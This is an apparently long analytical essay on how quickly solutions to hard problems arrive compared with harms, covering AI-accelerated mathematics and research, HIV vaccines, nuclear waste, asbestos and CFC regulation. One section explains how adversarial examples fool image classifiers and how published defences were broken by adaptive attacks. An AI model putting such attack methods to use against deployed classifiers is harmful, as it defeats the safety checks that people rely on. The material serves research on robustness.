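Cotton-Barratt's model accounts for these events better than a forecast based on elapsed time, because it relates success to total effort, and AI systems can add a great deal of effort in a few months. They may also use methods that earlier mathematicians could not, in which case past failures are weaker evidence of difficulty. The model still gives no usable number, because nobody knows how many person-years of mathematics are equivalent to a month of work by thousands of AI agents.

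Understanding AI describes a draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about 900 pages long, that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. He had shown it to other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement, but by his own account it still has a number of problems. If he can repair it, mathematicians were already close to a proof without AI in 2026, and AI brought it forward by perhaps a year or two.

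### How much AI speeds up a whole laboratory

AI's effect on the pace of ordinary research is harder to measure than its success on a single problem, and estimates have changed quickly. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a trial in early 2025 in which software developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they used AI. METR (2026) reported in February that developers were probably working faster with newer tools, but that a follow-up trial gave only very weak evidence of how much faster. METR had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once.

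In November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though its researchers would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. They had studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff from 12 August to 29 October 2026. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz quotes these findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but considered that share very uncertain.

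Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls and interviews, users of the strongest internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these estimates very little weight because people had put little effort into them.

Even if people answered 12 honestly, their work overall might only be twice as fast. If AI makes some kinds of work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, Amdahl's formula gives an overall speed-up of 2 when the faster kinds used to take about 55% of the time. Kwa, a METR researcher, makes a similar point about programming. As one of his readers spelled out, staff who used to spend half their time on other necessary work cannot double their output, however fast the programming becomes.

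A claim that AI makes people "four times as productive" needs a definition. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a demanding one. AI gives a fourfold acceleration if the company would be just as happy to give up AI and have staff who did everything four times as fast, including thinking and meetings. The essay calls it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached that level with the model Mythos.

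METR's estimate has serious limits. The public version leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative, which Anthropic removed to keep it from competitors. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the gain on other tasks. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. But METR may have underestimated the effect of automating more of the research. It found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the following twelve months, though it had changed its mind about the possible bottlenecks several times during the study.

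### When testing becomes the slow step

AI researchers work largely on computers and may need only hours or days to test a new idea, while most other scientists have to wait longer. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, describes validation as the new bottleneck in science. It says the biggest question for policymakers and science funders is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas.

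Suppose AI saves a scientist seven of the 45 hours she works each week. She can then do at most 18% more of the same work. If her laboratory's equipment is already in constant use, she cannot use the extra time to run more tests, and her backlog of untested hypotheses grows.

AI Snake Oil's *Could AI slow science?* compares producing more research to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at the toll booth. The number of scientific papers published per year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress by any available measure stayed constant or slowed. The essay argues that AI will probably widen this gap. The comparison between paper counts and progress depends on how one measures progress, which is much harder than counting papers.

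AI can help even if the backlog of untested ideas grows. Suppose a laboratory can test ten ideas a month, and one idea in twenty is good. If AI raises the supply of ideas from 20 a month to 60, the laboratory still finds a good one only every two months. But if AI can also rank the ideas, so that one in five of those tested is good, the laboratory finds two a month. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) treats choosing what to test as the central problem once reasoning is plentiful. When Google's Co-Scientist system ranked biomedical hypotheses, human experts still chose which ones to test in the laboratory. Such rankings help only if they are accurate, and people find that out by testing the ideas.

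An AI system that designed Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine instantly on 11 January 2020 would have saved only two days out of eleven months. AI could have saved far more time in the thirty years of research before that, because the missing steps were ideas and many of the experiments took only days or weeks.

### Why proofs may be a poor guide to other problems

A computer can check whether a Lean proof is correct. Independent groups checked all 17 million lines of the Riemann proof within a day, whereas testing a vaccine takes months, and the cancers from early X-ray work took decades to appear. The speed of checking matters because AI systems often succeed by making many attempts.

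Suppose a system finds a correct answer once in 1,000 attempts. With a perfect check, 5,000 attempts give a 99% chance of at least one correct answer, and the user can discard the wrong ones. Now suppose the check also passes 1% of the wrong answers. Of every 1,000 attempts, about one correct answer and ten wrong ones will pass, so 91% of the answers that pass are wrong. Making more attempts does not lower this percentage. If the answers are proposed safeguards and people find out which are wrong only by using them, the errors also do harm.

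Automatic checks also help in training. Developers improve a model by having it attempt problems and rewarding the answers that pass a check, so they can progress fastest on problems with reliable checks. The proofs may therefore exaggerate how good AI is at everything else. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

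Yudkowsky expects the methods to work for anything people can definitely test, which he thinks includes improving AI itself. He and the sceptics disagree about how much people can definitely test. Some work on safeguards clearly qualifies. For example, Fermi could count the neutrons from his reactor, and inspectors could test a boiler by pumping water into it.

Mathematicians also had the advantage of agreeing on what they wanted to prove. The people who checked the Riemann proof confirmed that the statement in the code matched the original hypothesis, whose meaning had been clear since 1859. People who work on a safeguard first have to decide what counts as safe, and they can leave out a risk. A computer-checked proof that an X-ray room met the 1928 recommendations would not have shown that the room protected anyone from leukaemia.

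Unlike a proof, a safeguard can also stop working when its surroundings change, as the navy's lime juice did. Researchers who hope to automate work on AI alignment face both difficulties. AI can help with them indirectly by designing better tests, for example by finding an early sign in the blood that predicts a cancer twenty years later. But somebody then has to confirm that the sign predicts the cancer, and the first confirmation takes twenty years unless there are old blood samples from people whose later health is on record.

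## Problems that stayed unsolved

Some problems remain unsolved after decades of well-funded work by capable people. Most of them are missing from histories of invention because of selection bias, so a forecaster has to look for them deliberately. HIV is an especially useful case because researchers found an effective treatment within about twelve years of identifying the virus but still have no vaccine after more than forty.

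### One virus, two outcomes

French researchers isolated HIV in 1983, and an American team showed in 1984 that it causes AIDS. That April the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, said she hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. The first American trial in people began in 1987, not much later than she had hoped, but the vaccines researchers tested did not work.

The first HIV drug, AZT, also came into use in 1987. It helped only for a while, because the virus became resistant. An untreated person produces roughly ten billion new virus particles a day, with many copying errors. Suppose that one particle in 100,000 carries a mutation that makes it resistant to a particular drug. Then 100,000 resistant particles appear every day, and they soon take over. If a second drug requires a different mutation, about one particle a day resists both. With a third drug, a particle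 that resists all three appears about once in 270 years. The real figures vary, and some mutations cause resistance to several drugs at once, but this is essentially why combinations of drugs kept working longer than single drugs.

In 1993, no drug could reliably suppress HIV, according to International Business Times' *Scientists Train Immune System to Control HIV Without Daily Drugs*. Effective combinations arrived in 1996, and the American death rate from HIV fell by almost half the following year. People who take the drugs daily can now live nearly as long as anyone else, and do not pass the virus to sexual partners while it is suppressed. But the drugs do not cure the infection. HIV persists in long-lived immune cells and usually returns within weeks if treatment stops.

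### Why the vaccine trials failed

A vaccine has to make the body produce its own defence, but HIV is unusually hard for the immune system to attack. Hindustan Times' *Train the cell, then deploy* gives three reasons. Sugars like those on human cells coat the virus, so the immune system largely overlooks it. The virus mutates so fast that it varies widely even within one patient. It also changes shape after infecting a cell. aidsmap's *Scientists are developing on-target HIV vaccines to avoid unhelpful immune responses* (2026) adds that antibodies tend to attack the most conspicuous parts of the virus. Those parts differ from strain to strain, so an antibody that recognises one strain misses most others.

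Vaccines against many diseases work even if they let a few cells become infected, because the immune system then clears the infection. An HIV vaccine cannot rely on this, because the virus establishes a lasting reservoir within days. Vaccine makers also had almost no examples of natural recovery to copy. Most people recover from COVID-19, which showed that an immune response could defeat that virus, but hardly anyone clears HIV on their own. Only about 4% of people who stop treatment still have the virus under control after 84 days.

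| Trial | Result |
|---|---|
| STEP | Stopped in 2007, with signs of a higher infection risk in some vaccinated men |
| RV144, Thailand | 31% fewer infections after three and a half years, reported in 2009 |
| HVTN 702, South Africa | No protection from a redesigned version of the Thai vaccines |
| Imbokodo | Stopped in 2021 for lack of effect |
| Mosaico | Stopped in 2023 for lack of effect |

The one favourable result, from the RV144 trial, is weak. In that trial, 51 vaccinated volunteers caught HIV, compared with 74 in a placebo group of the same size. If the vaccine had done nothing, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in 20. The failure of HVTN 702 makes chance a more plausible explanation, although that trial tested a modified vaccine in a population at higher risk. This may be why de Miguel writes in *Developing an HIV vaccine, one small step at a time* (2026)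 that no HIV vaccine has yet shown protection in a large trial.

Researchers now have a more specific plan, called germline targeting. They give a series of different injections, each meant to guide immature immune cells a step closer to making antibodies that work against many strains. In 2026, after 14 years of joint work by two Californian institutes, a vaccine of this kind raised antibodies to a protective level in a monkey with an ordinary immune system. Only one animal reached that level, and fewer than half responded at all. Nobody has tried the approach in a large human trial.

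Gray (2026) expects the next trial of whether a vaccine prevents HIV to be at least five years away. The trial she proposes would also test whether blood levels of certain antibodies predict protection. If they do, researchers could use blood tests to rule out a poor vaccine without waiting for thousands of volunteers to be exposed to the virus.

### A drug in place of a vaccine

People without HIV can also take HIV drugs to avoid infection. Daily pills for this have been available since 2012, but many people find them hard to take regularly. Lenacapavir largely removes that difficulty because it is injected only twice a year. It disrupts several stages of the virus's life cycle and does not depend on the immune system.

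In 2024, lenacapavir did so well in two large trials that an independent committee advised ending the randomised comparisons early, and all participants could then take it. NPR's *The drug lenacapavir is a mighty weapon against HIV* (2026) reports that none of the nearly 4,200 women in the first trial caught HIV during the following year. One participant caught it in the second trial, which covered men and gender-diverse people who have sex with men.

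The United States approved lenacapavir to prevent HIV in June 2025. Low-income countries could get generic versions by November 2026, according to The Global Fund's *Generic Lenacapavir Could Transform HIV Prevention* (2026). But the drug has only begun to reach the people who need it. South Africa, where about 160,000 people still catch HIV every year, introduced it in June 2026, according to allAfrica's *South Africa's Next HIV Battle Isn't About Science, It's About Access* (2026). Unlike a lasting vaccine, the drug protects people only while they keep returning for injections.

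The drug's success makes an HIV vaccine harder to test, because researchers cannot ethically deny volunteers good protection. Suppose a trial needs 100 infections to give a clear result, and 3% of unprotected volunteers would catch HIV each year. Researchers would have to follow about 3,300 unprotected people for a year, or about 83,000 if everyone took a drug that prevented 96% of infections.

### Images that fool neural networks

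In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues described a weakness in neural networks that classify images. A change too small for people to notice can make a network label a picture of a dog as an aeroplane. Researchers call such altered pictures adversarial examples.

An attacker who has a copy of the network can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the network's answer. The attacker shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that makes a mistake more likely, then repeats both steps while keeping the total change within a fixed limit.

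The usual test of a defence is CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. In the standard version, the attacker may change each colour value by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly after a set of strong attacks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists these record scores:

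| Published | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.8% | 0% |
| 2018 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2021 | 92.2% | 66.6% |
| 2023 | 93.3% | 71.1% |
| 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |

All these records rely on adversarial training, in which developers attack the network during training and teach it the right answers. Progress was rapid at first and then slowed. The 2024 model was still first in June 2026, when *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used it for comparison. Robustness also reduces accuracy on unaltered images, where the 98 defended CIFAR-10 networks in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) scored on average 12 percentage points below the best undefended one.

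Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, report a higher figure, 76.6%, from a network of coupled oscillators that start in random states. They tested it with a different set of attacks, suited to randomised networks, so the score is not directly comparable with those on the leaderboard. They also checked for several known signs of a misleading test, but many earlier defences that relied on randomness failed once other researchers attacked them, so this one needs independent testing too.

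More computing power alone will probably not make neural networks fully robust to adversarial attacks. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) extrapolates from many networks of different sizes, trained for the study, and predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take roughly a billion times as much computation as the paper's own record-setting model, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips then available.

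Part of the remaining gap comes from the test itself. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 altered images that had fooled their network, and often misclassified them too. The team judged that the attack had changed 727 of the images so much that their original labels no longer fitted. Assuming that people would correctly classify every image the network got right, human accuracy on the full test would be about 90%. The study was small, but it suggests that nobody should expect a score of 100%. With the 727 images removed, the network still scored only 79%, compared with 96% for people.

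*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) offers a geometric explanation for adversarial examples. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so each image is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Real photographs of cats vary in only about 20 independent ways. But the images that an ordinary network confidently calls cats, most of which look like noise to people, vary in about 3,060. They fill so much of the space that some lie very close to any picture of a dog, so a small change to the picture can make the network call it a cat. Across 18 networks, these images varied in fewer ways for the more robust networks, as the explanation predicts, but in far too many even for the best.

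### Defences that passed the wrong test

Researchers have proposed many other defences, and most seemed to work until somebody else tested them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-examined nine that a leading conference had accepted that year. Seven worked mainly by making the attacker's calculation fail. Some, for example, added a rounding step so that a tiny change to a pixel seemed to have no effect on the answer. Harmful images still existed just as close to the originals, but the usual method could no longer find them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner replaced the awkward steps with smooth approximations and averaged over any randomness. They broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly, but adversarial training withstood their tests.

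Better testing habits did not make defences against adversarial examples reliable. In 2017 almost nobody tested a new defence with attacks designed for it, but by 2020 nearly everyone did. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues nevertheless defeated all thirteen recent defences they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), using only known techniques. The result shows that inventors often attack their own work less effectively than outsiders do. It does not give a failure rate for all defences, because the researchers chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas.

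A more recent defence combined a network's judgements of noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, and scored 62% on CIFAR-10 in a standard test. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues cut this to 11% in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024). One of the defence's inventors had found that a bug in their first attempt allowed changes ten times too large, but the defence still failed after they fixed the bug.

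Athalye and colleagues point out that defenders are at a disadvantage because they have to show that no attack can work, while an attacker needs to find only one that does. High average scores can also give a false sense of safety. If a network withstands attacks on 74% of images, an attacker who can try ten independent images has about a 95% chance of succeeding with at least one.

### Burying nuclear waste

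Unlike HIV and adversarial examples, spent nuclear fuel had a possible solution almost from the start. In 1957 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences proposed burying radioactive waste deep underground, preferably in salt. Nearly seventy years later, no country has begun permanent disposal of spent fuel from power stations.

In the United States, the main obstacle to disposing of spent nuclear fuel has been political. A 1982 law committed the government to start taking the fuel from power companies in 1998. In 1987 Congress restricted the search for a disposal site to Yucca Mountain in Nevada, despite fierce opposition from the state. The government tried to withdraw its licence application for the site in 2010. The nuclear regulator's staff finished reviewing the design in 2015 and found that it met nearly all the safety requirements, but the government still lacked the land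 and water rights it needed.

Technical doubts had stopped an earlier plan to use a salt mine at Lyons, Kansas. The government chose the site around 1970 and dropped it within about two years, partly because old boreholes nearby could have let water in.

Finland settled the political questions much sooner. It began planning in 1983, according to El Periódico de Ceuta's *Finlandia acerca a Onkalo a su apertura* (2026). NS Energy's *Spent Nuclear Fuel* describes the next steps. Parliament banned exports of spent fuel in 1994. The power companies then formed a joint company, Posiva, which chose a site beside the Olkiluoto nuclear plant in 1999 with the local council's consent. Parliament ratified the decision in 2001.

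The technical work and safety reviews took another 25 years. Posiva dug down to the planned depth to examine the rock, and developed new ways to measure cracks and groundwater. It got a construction licence in 2015 and applied for an operating licence at the end of 2021. The Finnish nuclear regulator, STUK, was supposed to give its opinion by the end of 2023, but the government extended the deadline three times. STUK's *Käytetyn ydinpolttoaineen loppusijoitus voi alkaa, kun se tiedetään turvalliseksi* attributes the delay partly to changes Posiva had made to its design. For example, Posiva had switched to a different clay and still had to show how it would behave over tens of thousands of years.

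Finland's government granted the operating licence for the Onkalo nuclear fuel repository on 22 October 2026. According to OKDiario's *Nadie lo había hecho antes* (2026), workers will seal the fuel in iron canisters with a 5-centimetre copper shell, lower them about 430 metres into the bedrock and pack them in clay that swells when wet. The site can take 6,500 tonnes of uranium in about 3,300 canisters. Disposal has not started. According to UA.News' *Finland grants licence to Onkalo nuclear fuel repository*, Posiva must first complete its tests and get STUK's final approval, and it has not announced a starting date.

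The delay in burying spent nuclear fuel has done less harm than its length suggests. The fuel has to cool in pools for 20 to 50 years before burial, so a repository that opened in the 1980s would have had little to bury. The waste also stays dangerous for so long that a permanent solution can still come in time, if people maintain the temporary stores until then.

### What made these problems hard

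The three problems share some features that could explain why they have lasted so long. HIV treatment is in the table for comparison.

| Problem | Does something adapt to the solution? | Feedback on attempts | Natural example of success | Standard required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | Yes, the virus mutates | Blood tests within weeks | Almost none | Suppress the virus while the patient takes the drugs |
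| HIV vaccine | Yes, the virus mutates | Trials that last years | Almost none | Stop the virus before it settles in the body |
| Adversarial examples | Yes, attackers study each defence | Quick but often misleading | Human vision | Withstand every small change |
| Spent nuclear fuel | No | None within a lifetime | Ancient ore deposits | Hold for tens of thousands of years |

HIV treatment succeeded even though the virus adapts and there was no natural example of recovery to copy. Treatment had quicker feedback and an easier goal than vaccine development. Doctors could measure the virus in a patient's blood, change the drugs and measure again, and they could save lives without removing the virus.

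Lenacapavir, a drug that prevents HIV infection, complicates this explanation. It has to stop the same virus from settling in the body, and its final trials also took years, yet it succeeded. Its developers had good evidence before those trials began because the drug had already suppressed HIV in infected patients. Vaccine researchers had no early measurement that reliably predicted protection. The drug's makers also controlled what entered the body, while a vaccine maker has to get the immune system to produce something it rarely produces by itself. Comparing the drug with HIV vaccines does not show how much each of these two advantages mattered.

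Work on adversarial examples shows that quick feedback helps only if it is accurate. A team can test a defence within days, but if the test attack is weak, an ineffective defence can appear to work, and other researchers may then build on it. Engineers working on nuclear waste cannot get quick feedback, because a full test would take 10,000 years, so they have to combine short experiments, calculations and evidence from nature. At Oklo in Gabon, for instance, uranium ore sustained chain reactions about two billion years ago, and much of the waste has stayed close to where it formed.

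A solution found in nature shows that a problem can be solved, but not how to solve it. For example, people easily recognise slightly altered pictures, but more than a decade of research has not given neural networks the same ability.

None of these features always prevents a solution. Airlines became extremely safe because crashes were visible and investigators could learn from them. The first nuclear reactor worked even though nobody then knew of a natural one. The three problems here were also chosen because they lasted, so we cannot infer from them how often such features lead to failure. A forecaster should therefore treat the features as reasons to expect a longer search, especially where several occur together and researchers cannot reliably tell a good attempt from a bad one.

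### When something else removes the harm

Partial solutions still limited the harm. By UN estimates, annual AIDS deaths fell from about 2.1 million in 2004 to about 630,000 in 2024, mostly because of treatment, although there was still no vaccine or widely usable cure. Water pools and thick steel and concrete casks keep spent nuclear fuel safe for decades, but they need guards and maintenance.

The comparable measures for image classifiers are outside the network, such as keeping the model secret, adding a second kind of sensor or having a person check important decisions. These measures can make an attack harder or less damaging, but they do not make the classifier robust, and a determined attacker may get around them.

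Substitutes can also delay the full solution. Safe temporary storage lets governments postpone an unpopular decision about where to bury waste, and good preventive drugs make HIV vaccines harder to test. The delay may be worth accepting. HIV drugs have saved millions of lives, and a forecaster in 1984 who predicted only when a vaccine would arrive would have missed them.

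## From a known solution to its use, and the race with the harm

A solution prevents no harm until people use it. Known precautions against X-rays took 24 years to become international recommendations, and a recommended test for steamboat boilers took 35 years to become American law. The time between a known solution and its general use is called the adoption lag. For asbestos, it lasted most of the twentieth century. It was much shorter for the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, although they, like asbestos, were cheap, useful and profitable.

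### A hundred years of warnings about asbestos

Asbestos is a mineral that splits into fine fibres and does not burn. Mining began in Canada in 1879, and within 20 years manufacturers were making more than 100 products from it. Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos* describes the warnings that followed. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that the dust had injured workers' lungs and that its particles looked jagged, like glass, under a microscope. A year later a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a man of 33 who said he was the only survivor of the ten people in his workroom. In 1906 a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among women who worked with asbestos textiles, and included designs for equipment to capture the dust at its source.

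A partial remedy was therefore in print by 1906. That year Murray told a British government inquiry about his patient, but added that factories were reportedly taking more care with dust than before. Nobody checked either statement, and the inquiry did not list asbestos as a cause of industrial disease. By 1918 American and Canadian insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

Britain issued the world's first rules on asbestos dust in 1931, after a government study found scarred lungs in 66% of workers with 20 or more years in the industry. The rules covered only parts of the manufacturing process and left out people who used the products, such as insulation workers, who often breathed more dust. Inspectors brought two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968.

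Evidence that asbestos caused cancer did not speed up action much. In 1955 Richard Doll found that long-serving workers at one factory had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer, and the company's directors tried to suppress his results. In 1960 researchers in South Africa described 47 patients with mesothelioma, a cancer that attacks the lining of the chest or abdomen and hardly ever occurs without asbestos. All but two had been near asbestos, some of them as children playing on waste dumps. Most experts accepted by 1964 that asbestos caused the disease, but Britain's ban on all asbestos did not take effect until 1999, which was 101 years after Deane's warning.

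The diseases develop slowly, which helps to explain this. Lung cancer typically appeared 20 to 25 years after a worker's first exposure, and mesothelioma about 40 years after. By the time doctors had counted the victims, factories had usually become less dusty, so companies could say that the deaths reflected old conditions and the new ones were safe. Nobody could prove them wrong for another 20 to 40 years, and by then they could say the same again. Workers who showed Gee around British plants in the 1980s pointed to the healthy pensioners who came to the annual party, a group that excluded everyone who had died of asbestos diseases.

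Money explains much of the rest. Many American oil refineries already used mineral wool for insulation in the 1940s and 1950s, and by the 1970s there were substitutes for most uses of asbestos. These substitutes spread slowly, partly because asbestos companies formed cartels to hold them back and partly because asbestos was so cheap. Its price left out the cost of illness, which workers, their families and the health service bore. Turner Brothers, a large British manufacturer, made almost £9 million in 1965, its best year, while still paying some workers' widows £1 a week under arrangements that had hardly changed since the 1930s.

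Companies eventually had to pay. The world's largest asbestos company, Johns Manville, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 because of the claims against it, and in 1994 Turner Brothers arranged to pay up to £1 billion. But liability is a weak deterrent when companies pay decades after they profit. At 7% interest, a company that expects to pay £1 in 30 years needs to set aside only 13 pence today, and the managers responsible will probably have retired by then.

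The Dutch government expected 52,600 asbestos victims between 1969 and 2030. A study for Greenpeace Netherlands estimated that banning asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993 would have prevented about 34,000 of them, or roughly 1,200 for each year of delay. Greenpeace is a campaigning organisation, so the exact figure deserves some caution, but a number this large is plausible given how long mesothelioma takes to appear.

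### Thirteen years from warning to treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers used in spray cans and refrigerators. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that they could destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. According to the chronology in the University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC’s*, the United States banned CFCs as aerosol propellants in 1978, a United Nations group began drafting an agreement in 1981, and 20 nations signed the Vienna Convention in March 1985. The convention required no cuts. Two months later the British Antarctic Survey reported a hole in the ozone layer, where ozone fell 60% below its earlier level for part of the year, according to Times Higher Education's *A warm weather warning*. In 1987 the Montreal Protocol called for halving CFC emissions by 1999.

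Governments later tightened the treaty. It has ended 99% of the world's production of ozone-depleting chemicals, as *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018) records.

Substitutes for CFCs came much faster than the industry had suggested. Third Bit's *Lessons from Ozone* (2026) recounts that DuPont argued for years that alternatives were technically impossible, then announced workable ones shortly after the Montreal Protocol. But DuPont, which had a quarter of the world market, had already identified the leading substitute, HFC-134a, in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980, according to Dialogue Earth. It had little reason to build factories for a new gas while the old one was legal. When a company calls a safeguard impossible, it may therefore mean that the safeguard would be unprofitable under present rules, and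 changing the rules can shorten the wait considerably.

Pielke, in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, explains that American policymakers first restricted non-essential uses of CFCs, at little cost to businesses and consumers, and left the uses without substitutes until later. They did not wait for scientists to agree, and the science became less certain in the late 1970s and early 1980s as researchers discovered how complicated the chemistry was.

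Having a few large producers also helped, because governments had few companies to win over and some of those could profit from the change. By the time of the Montreal talks, several large producers had begun research on substitutes, as earth.fm's *Back from the brink* describes, and they expected to sell them. But concentration doesn't always speed adoption. The asbestos industry was concentrated enough to run cartels, and it used them to protect a mineral for which it had no comparable replacement. Adoption depended on whether the most influential companies would gain or lose from the remedy.

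Negotiations had been under way for four years when the ozone hole made the harm visible and probably hastened the cuts. Liability probably played little part, since nobody could trace one person's skin cancer to one company's gas. The treaty instead put pressure on reluctant countries through trade. A country that stayed out could not buy CFCs from members or sell them products made with CFCs, and by the early 1990s this had become expensive.

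A quick substitution can solve one hazard but create another that needs its own solution, as happened with both CFCs and asbestos. The HFCs that replaced CFCs do not harm ozone, but some warm the climate thousands of times as strongly as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Some synthetic fibres that replaced asbestos can also cause cancer, as British safety officials predicted in 1979, because they too are long, thin and durable. For refrigerators, hydrocarbons were a better option than HFCs. Engineers working with Greenpeace took only a few months to build a prototype that used them, and more than a billion such refrigerators are now in use.

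### How much the warnings can teach

The asbestos study comes from *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a collection of case studies from the European Environment Agency, which advises the European Union. The agency asked experts to date the first warnings about each hazard, trace what people did with them, and describe the costs and benefits. It published a second volume under the same title in 2013. According to PreventionWeb's summary, people in most of the new cases ignored or sidelined warnings until damage was inevitable, but five cases showed the benefit of a quick response. The agency concludes in the second volume that societies now adopt technology faster but make policy more slowly, at least where problems are complex and linked.

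These histories are good evidence about what causes delay but poor evidence about how far to trust an early warning. The agency mostly chose hazards that had turned out to be real, so nearly all the warnings in the histories proved correct. The second volume includes a chapter on false positives that addresses this objection (listed in Collaborative on Health and the Environment, 2013). The chapter examines 88 supposed false alarms and accepts only four as false. It leaves out alarms that never led to regulation and those on which the evidence was still unsettled. Its result suggests that governments seldom regulate harmless things by mistake, but does not show that warnings are seldom wrong.

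The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects more broadly to the precautionary principle, which the European Environment Agency defends and which favours acting before proof of harm is complete. He argues that precautions carry risks too, so a strong version of the principle would forbid both acting and not acting. The agency accepts in its own conclusions that regulators must weigh the costs of being too strict against those of being too permissive. In 1967 *The Lancet* argued this way for asbestos, saying it could save more lives than it endangered. Fireproofing did save lives. Theatre fires had killed 2,216 people in the 1870s and 1880s, and one writer claimed that asbestos could have saved 95% of them. But Gee and Greenberg cite an estimate of 250,000 to 400,000 deaths from asbestos in the European Union over the following 35 years. The journal was right to compare the risks, but it badly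 misjudged their sizes and offered little evidence that asbestos was irreplaceable.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge's dilemma is that nobody knows what a technology will do while it is new and easy to change, and by the time people learn what needs changing, change has become expensive.

Suppose that the number of machines of a new type doubles every two years. Replacing them all would cost £1 million today and £8 million in six years, when people will know whether they are dangerous. Waiting costs, on average, £8 million multiplied by the chance that the machines prove dangerous, so replacing them now is cheaper if that chance is more than one in eight. Harm during the six years would be a further reason to act early. But people who act early may replace the wrong part and have to pay again.

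Collingridge advised keeping decisions easy to correct. For example, a builder who puts insulation behind removable panels can replace it cheaply if it later proves dangerous. This flexibility usually costs something at the start, and it cannot reverse harm already done.

Both sides of the dilemma appear in the dispute about slowing AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to reveal how dangerous ones might behave. He compares learning from those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are capable enough to learn from. But the period when people know enough and can still act easily may be short. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he notes that AI models took only four years to go from barely writing a coherent line of code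 to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, expects that research alone could take decades to produce mature methods for managing AI risks. As a middle course between premature rules and long delay, he proposes that companies adopt rough safeguards early, label them as provisional and keep revising them, much as they do with their products. His advice resembles Collingridge's, because a provisional rule is easier to correct. It depends on companies finding the faults in their safeguards before those faults cause serious harm.

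### A model of the race

A simple model shows how much the adoption lag matters. Suppose researchers find the solution at a constant rate *a*, as in the simplest model of mathematical conjectures, and the harm arrives at a constant rate *b*. If the median time to the solution is 20 years, *a* is (ln 2)/20, or about 0.035 a year. If the median time to the harm is 10 years, *b* is about 0.069 a year. If people could use the solution as soon as researchers found it, it would come before the harm with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*), or one in three.

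Now suppose that people need *L* years to adopt the solution. The probability that researchers find it in a short interval d*t* around time *t* is *a* exp(−*at*) d*t*. For the solution to be in time, the harm must stay away until *t* + *L*, which has probability exp(−*b*(*t* + *L*)). Multiplying the two and adding up over all possible discovery times gives

*P* = ∫₀^∞ *a* exp(−*at*) exp(−*b*(*t* + *L*)) d*t* = *a*/(*a* + *b*) · exp(−*bL*)

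The term *a*/(*a* + *b*) is the chance that the discovery comes before the harm, and exp(−*bL*) is the chance that the harm then does not occur during the lag. With a lag of five years, exp(−*bL*) is about 0.71, which lowers the product of the two from 33% to 24%.

If AI sped up research and the approach of the harm equally, but not adoption, the chance of success would fall. Suppose both became three times as fast. The discovery would still come before the harm one time in three, but factories, regulators and users would still need five years to adopt the solution, and the harm would be approaching three times as fast during those years. The lag factor would fall to 0.35, and the chance of success to about 12%.

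| Situation | Chance that the solution is in use first |
|---|---|
| Medians of 20 and 10 years, no lag | 33% |
| Same medians, five-year lag | 24% |
| Research and harm three times as fast, five-year lag | 12% |
| Fast case, with research twice as fast again | 18% |
| Fast case, with the lag cut to one year | 27% |
| Fast case, with a safeguard that halves the rate of harm | 30% |
| Fast case, with the harm held off for the first five years | 33% |

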